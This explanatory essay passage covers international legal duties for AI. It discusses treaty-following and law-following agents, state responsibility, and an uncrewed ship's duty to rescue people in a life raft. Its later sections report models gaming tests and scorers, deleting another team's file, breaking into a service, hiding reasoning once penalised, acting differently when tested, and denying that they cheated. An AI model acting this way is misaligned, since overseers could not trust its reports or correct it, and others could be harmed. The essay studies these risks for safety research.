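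*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues for a broader duty, under which states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though no AI treaty spells this out. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero. The paper applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. It considers this a general principle of international law, so states cannot avoid it by staying out of a particular treaty. The paper also relies on human-rights law, which requires states to protect the right to life.

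The precautionary principle is the most doubtful part. It appears in many environmental agreements, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content, and a government could deny that it binds states outside those agreements. The right to life is firmer support, because courts have long held that states must take reasonable measures against known threats to life, including threats from private people. But a state owes human-rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, so it is arguable how much Singapore owes to somebody in Mexico.

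The duty is also vague about what a government has to do. One state might license powerful models, another might ban some of them, and a third might rely on voluntary tests and insist that these were enough. A court could more easily condemn a state that had done nothing than choose between these policies.

Such a duty is attractive for ownerless agents because it falls on states and does not depend on finding a principal. Suppose the orphaned agent had spread through hospital networks and was disabling ventilators. Finland could not excuse inaction by saying that the programmer was dead. It would need a law that let officials order a hosting company to act within hours, and an office that responded to calls from Mexico. If Finland had done nothing despite weeks of clear warnings, its response would be hard to call reasonable.

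Druzin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires that certain systems can be safely deactivated, though they question how well such measures would work in practice. A shutdown mechanism is of little use if the only person who knew about it has died. Finland could require hosting companies to keep their own way of isolating an agent and copying its records, and to practise using it.

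## Building legal obligations into the AI itself

A hosting company can isolate an agent that runs on its own servers, but nobody can do that to a ship that has lost its link in mid-ocean or to a copy of an open model on a hijacked computer. Where nobody can enforce a rule from outside, developers could try to build a system that follows it anyway.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes AI agents as de facto subjects of law. An agent that puts a fraudulent forecast in an investor pitch, for example, has done something the law forbids people to do, even though the agent is not a legal person.

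Kolt compares two accounts of why people obey the law. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined legal duty by the threat of punishment. H. L. A. Hart, writing in the twentieth century, thought that people in a working legal system take an "internal point of view", meaning that they use rules as standards for judging their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching.

Punishment may work badly on AI. Kolt doubts that developers will want to make their agents vulnerable to penalties such as confiscation or deletion, or that such penalties would deter the agents. Punishment also depends on somebody noticing the offence. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to maximise profit legally. It might find loopholes that no human would ever recognise.

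An agent with the attitude Hart describes would respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, but Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. A flag state needs only software that does what the rule requires even when no one is monitoring it, whether or not it has that attitude.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. Much of the law is hard to apply to AI agents because it refers to human characteristics, such as a guilty mind or the care a reasonable person would take. Some writers therefore propose that an agent avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it.

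AI companies already train models to follow written documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. When Kolt wrote, the "hard constraints" in that constitution did not include obeying the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every company could in principle be required to begin its constitution with the same overriding section. Kolt suggests that this section could be about law.

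### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to governments. Two or more states would agree on a treaty and deploy only agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach it.

Suppose two rival states promise not to attack each other's power grids, and both use thousands of AI agents for intelligence work. An agent that was loyal to its government but not bound by law might attack a grid without orders because it judged that this would help its government. The victim could not tell this from an attack the government had ordered, so even a government that meant to keep its promise would struggle to prove it. Agents built to refuse to carry out such attacks would make the promise more believable, and might let the two states rely on less intrusive inspections.

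Officials may also find it easier to break promises through machines. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

In one possible design, the agent would reason about the treaty before accepting a goal or taking an action. If an official told it to map a foreign power company's network, it would look for relevant provisions and find the ban on attacking power grids. It would work out what "attack" could plausibly mean, consult any rulings or other sources the treaty allowed, and estimate how likely mapping the network was to breach the ban. The treaty could set a maximum acceptable legal risk, above which the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

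Doing this before every action would be slow and expensive. The agent could do it only when it is unsure, or reuse another agent's analysis of the same question. The treaty could be far longer than usual, with separate rules for a particular military base or submarine cable. But diplomats would still have to agree on every page, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions.

The treaty would bind the states, and it would constrain their AI agents only through how the states design them. A sophisticated agent might exploit this by reasoning that the ban did not apply to it because it was neither a party to the treaty nor an organ of a party. The states could close that loophole by specifying in the treaty which agents it covers.

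### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agent would interpret a treaty using the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). It would read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider how the parties had since applied the treaty, and any other relevant international law. If the meaning was still unclear or absurd, it could turn to the negotiating records.

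Current models can do some of this. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a prestigious mock trial in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more serious problem when they asked models about customary international law. The models correctly described how to identify a customary rule but did not apply that method. They drew on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations, when the method calls for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

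A government could also plant false evidence of how states apply the treaty. The Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, has published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. An authenticated archive of state practice would offer some protection if the agents used no other source.

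Even with honest sources, each side's agents might choose the most favourable reading they could defend, as government lawyers often do. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could create a special tribunal whose rulings all the agents would follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases before any agent faced them. This seems better than leaving interpretation to the agents, because both sides' agents would follow the same interpretation and humans would have the final say. But states might leave the treaty if the tribunal's rulings drifted too far from what they had intended.

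### How the deploying state remains responsible

*Treaty-Following AI* argues against making agents international legal persons, because this would blur the responsibility of the states that deploy them. The paper would instead attribute an agent's conduct to the deploying state under the International Law Commission's existing articles on state responsibility. Under the Commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", but a person deploying or instructing the agent may meet this requirement.

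One route is Article 8, which covers conduct under a state's direction or control. The paper argues that a state effectively controls its AI agents because it instructs them, supplies their computing power and can stop them at any moment. This argument is weakest for machines that lose contact with their operators, which are also the ones that most need built-in rules. A government cannot stop an autonomous patrol boat that has lost its communications link, so the government's responsibility would have to rest on having sent the boat out.

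The paper's other suggestion avoids this difficulty. The treaty could expressly make each party responsible for the agents it deploys, or even for every agent operating from its territory. Private companies cannot be parties to a treaty, so governments would also have to pass laws requiring companies' agents to comply.

### An uncrewed ship finds a life raft

New treaties can be written with software in mind, but most of the law of the sea was written for people. Suppose the container ship loses contact with its remote operations centre in Busan, and its infrared camera then detects a life raft with several warm shapes in it.

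Article 98 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges flag states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger, if they can do so without seriously endangering the ship, its crew or its passengers. A master who learns that people are in distress must go to them with all possible speed, as far as can reasonably be expected.

This ship's master is in Busan and doesn't know about the raft. Article 98 imposes no duty on software, so software built to follow its literal wording could fail to respond. The flag state therefore has to require, before it approves the ship, that the software do what the article would oblige a master on the bridge to do.

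| The software must | In the case of the raft |
|---|---|
| Know | Whether the shapes are people, whether they are in danger, how rough the sea is, and whether another ship is closer |
| Weigh | The danger to the ship, the risk of running over or swamping the raft, and how long the survivors can wait |
| Be able to do | Stop nearby, send a distress alert without using the failed link, speak to the survivors, lift people too weak to climb, and shelter them |

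The camera may be wrong, since people fishing from a small boat at night can look much like survivors. Suppose a detour costs $10,000 and the flag state values saving a life at $5 million. The detour is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of saving one person. With a threshold that low, the ship would make many detours for false alarms such as driftwood, so it needs a cheaper way to check first, such as a better camera or a small drone.

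The duty to help may also conflict with the shipping code, under which the software should not change the voyage plan by itself and may have to stop the ship when it loses contact. The master can resolve this by approving rescue detours before departure, and the owner can write an exception into the fallback plan.

Leite Neves da Luz notes that the code also calls for rescue plans specific to each ship. Even a ship that could not lift anyone aboard could stay beside a life raft, shield it from the wind, drop supplies and broadcast the raft's position. If its software counted only lifting people aboard as rescue, the ship might sail on without giving any of this help.

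If the ship did sail past the raft, it would be hard to blame a master who didn't know the raft was there. The flag state would be in a worse position than the master if it had approved the ship without asking whether the ship could help anyone. The ship's logs should show whether the software failed to detect the raft, or detected it and the ship carried on anyway.

### Vague rules and conflicting duties

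"Serious danger" and "reasonably be expected" are vague, and software might interpret them strangely. Human masters have to apply the same words, but they can draw on experience and on how other sailors would judge their decisions. The flag state could give the software some of this guidance by deciding sample cases in advance, such as how close to approach a raft in four-metre waves.

A bad answer would do more damage in software than from a human master, because every ship with the same program would repeat it. But one update could correct them all, whereas a court's punishment of one careless master can influence others only if they hear about it.

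Conflicting obligations are harder to deal with. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules, and there may be hundreds of them. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests anticipating likely conflicts in the treaty itself, which is sensible. It also suggests that an agent could consult one other body of law at a time, perhaps chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. But an agent that started with trade law might then reach a different answer from one that started with human rights law.

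A group of agents could also break a treaty without any one of them appearing to do so. If one agent mapped a power grid, another wrote the malicious code and a third delivered it, each might conclude that its own part was lawful.

### Tampering and verification

A government could retrain its agents after signing the treaty or give them secret instructions. It could also use agents that nominally belong to a private company, or run unrestricted ones in a hidden data centre.

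The parties could publish their agents' standing instructions and let each other check that the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, match an approved version. A large data centre is hard to hide, partly because of the electricity it uses. These measures would work better against a large secret programme than against a single agent, since an unrestricted model might run on only a few computers.

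It is also hard to know whether an approved agent will follow the treaty. Kolt notes that models often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Reading an agent's written reasoning helps only up to a point. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which researchers penalised models for reasoning openly about misbehaviour, and the models learned to leave that reasoning out.

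One proposed safeguard is to have agents connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. A ship that has lost its link cannot reach the server, so it would have to carry the checking program on board, and inspectors could examine the records in port.

The parties could instead test the agents until both sides were satisfied with their decisions, without knowing exactly how the agents reached them. People similarly accept rulings from judges whose minds they cannot read. This is reasonable for situations that come up often enough to test, but the tests may omit rare ones, such as encountering a life raft in mid-Atlantic.

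### How reliably current models keep to rules

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst performer, cheated in 62.8 per cent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

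The test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes an illegitimate shortcut instead of doing the job. It might tamper with the program that scores its work, reach a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The results are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences between the best models mean little.

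Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but is not enough to stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but four models cheated more after being warned. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

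Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, which ran each of five models 475 times, the models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Neither questioning the models nor reading their reasoning revealed every case. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), so a treaty inspector could not rely on an agent's own account of its compliance.

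These tests do not directly measure obedience to law. Whoever sets the task makes the rules, and an agent that breaks them by searching the web for an answer is usually acting legally. Cheating can also involve breaking the law, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test. But an agent could score perfectly by doing exactly what its user wanted, even if that was illegal. A treaty-following agent has to refuse illegal instructions, and a low cheating rate is no evidence that it would.

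Tests of legal compliance would have to give agents instructions that conflict with the law. Kolt describes unpublished work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that measures whether agents commit insider trading, produce deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. In some cases, telling an agent to obey the relevant law improved its behaviour.

A flag state could test an uncrewed ship in the same way. It could cut the link, put heated dummies in a raft and instruct the software to arrive on time whatever happened. It should vary the scene between trials and include some boats whose crews are only fishing, so that the software cannot pass by learning to recognise the test.
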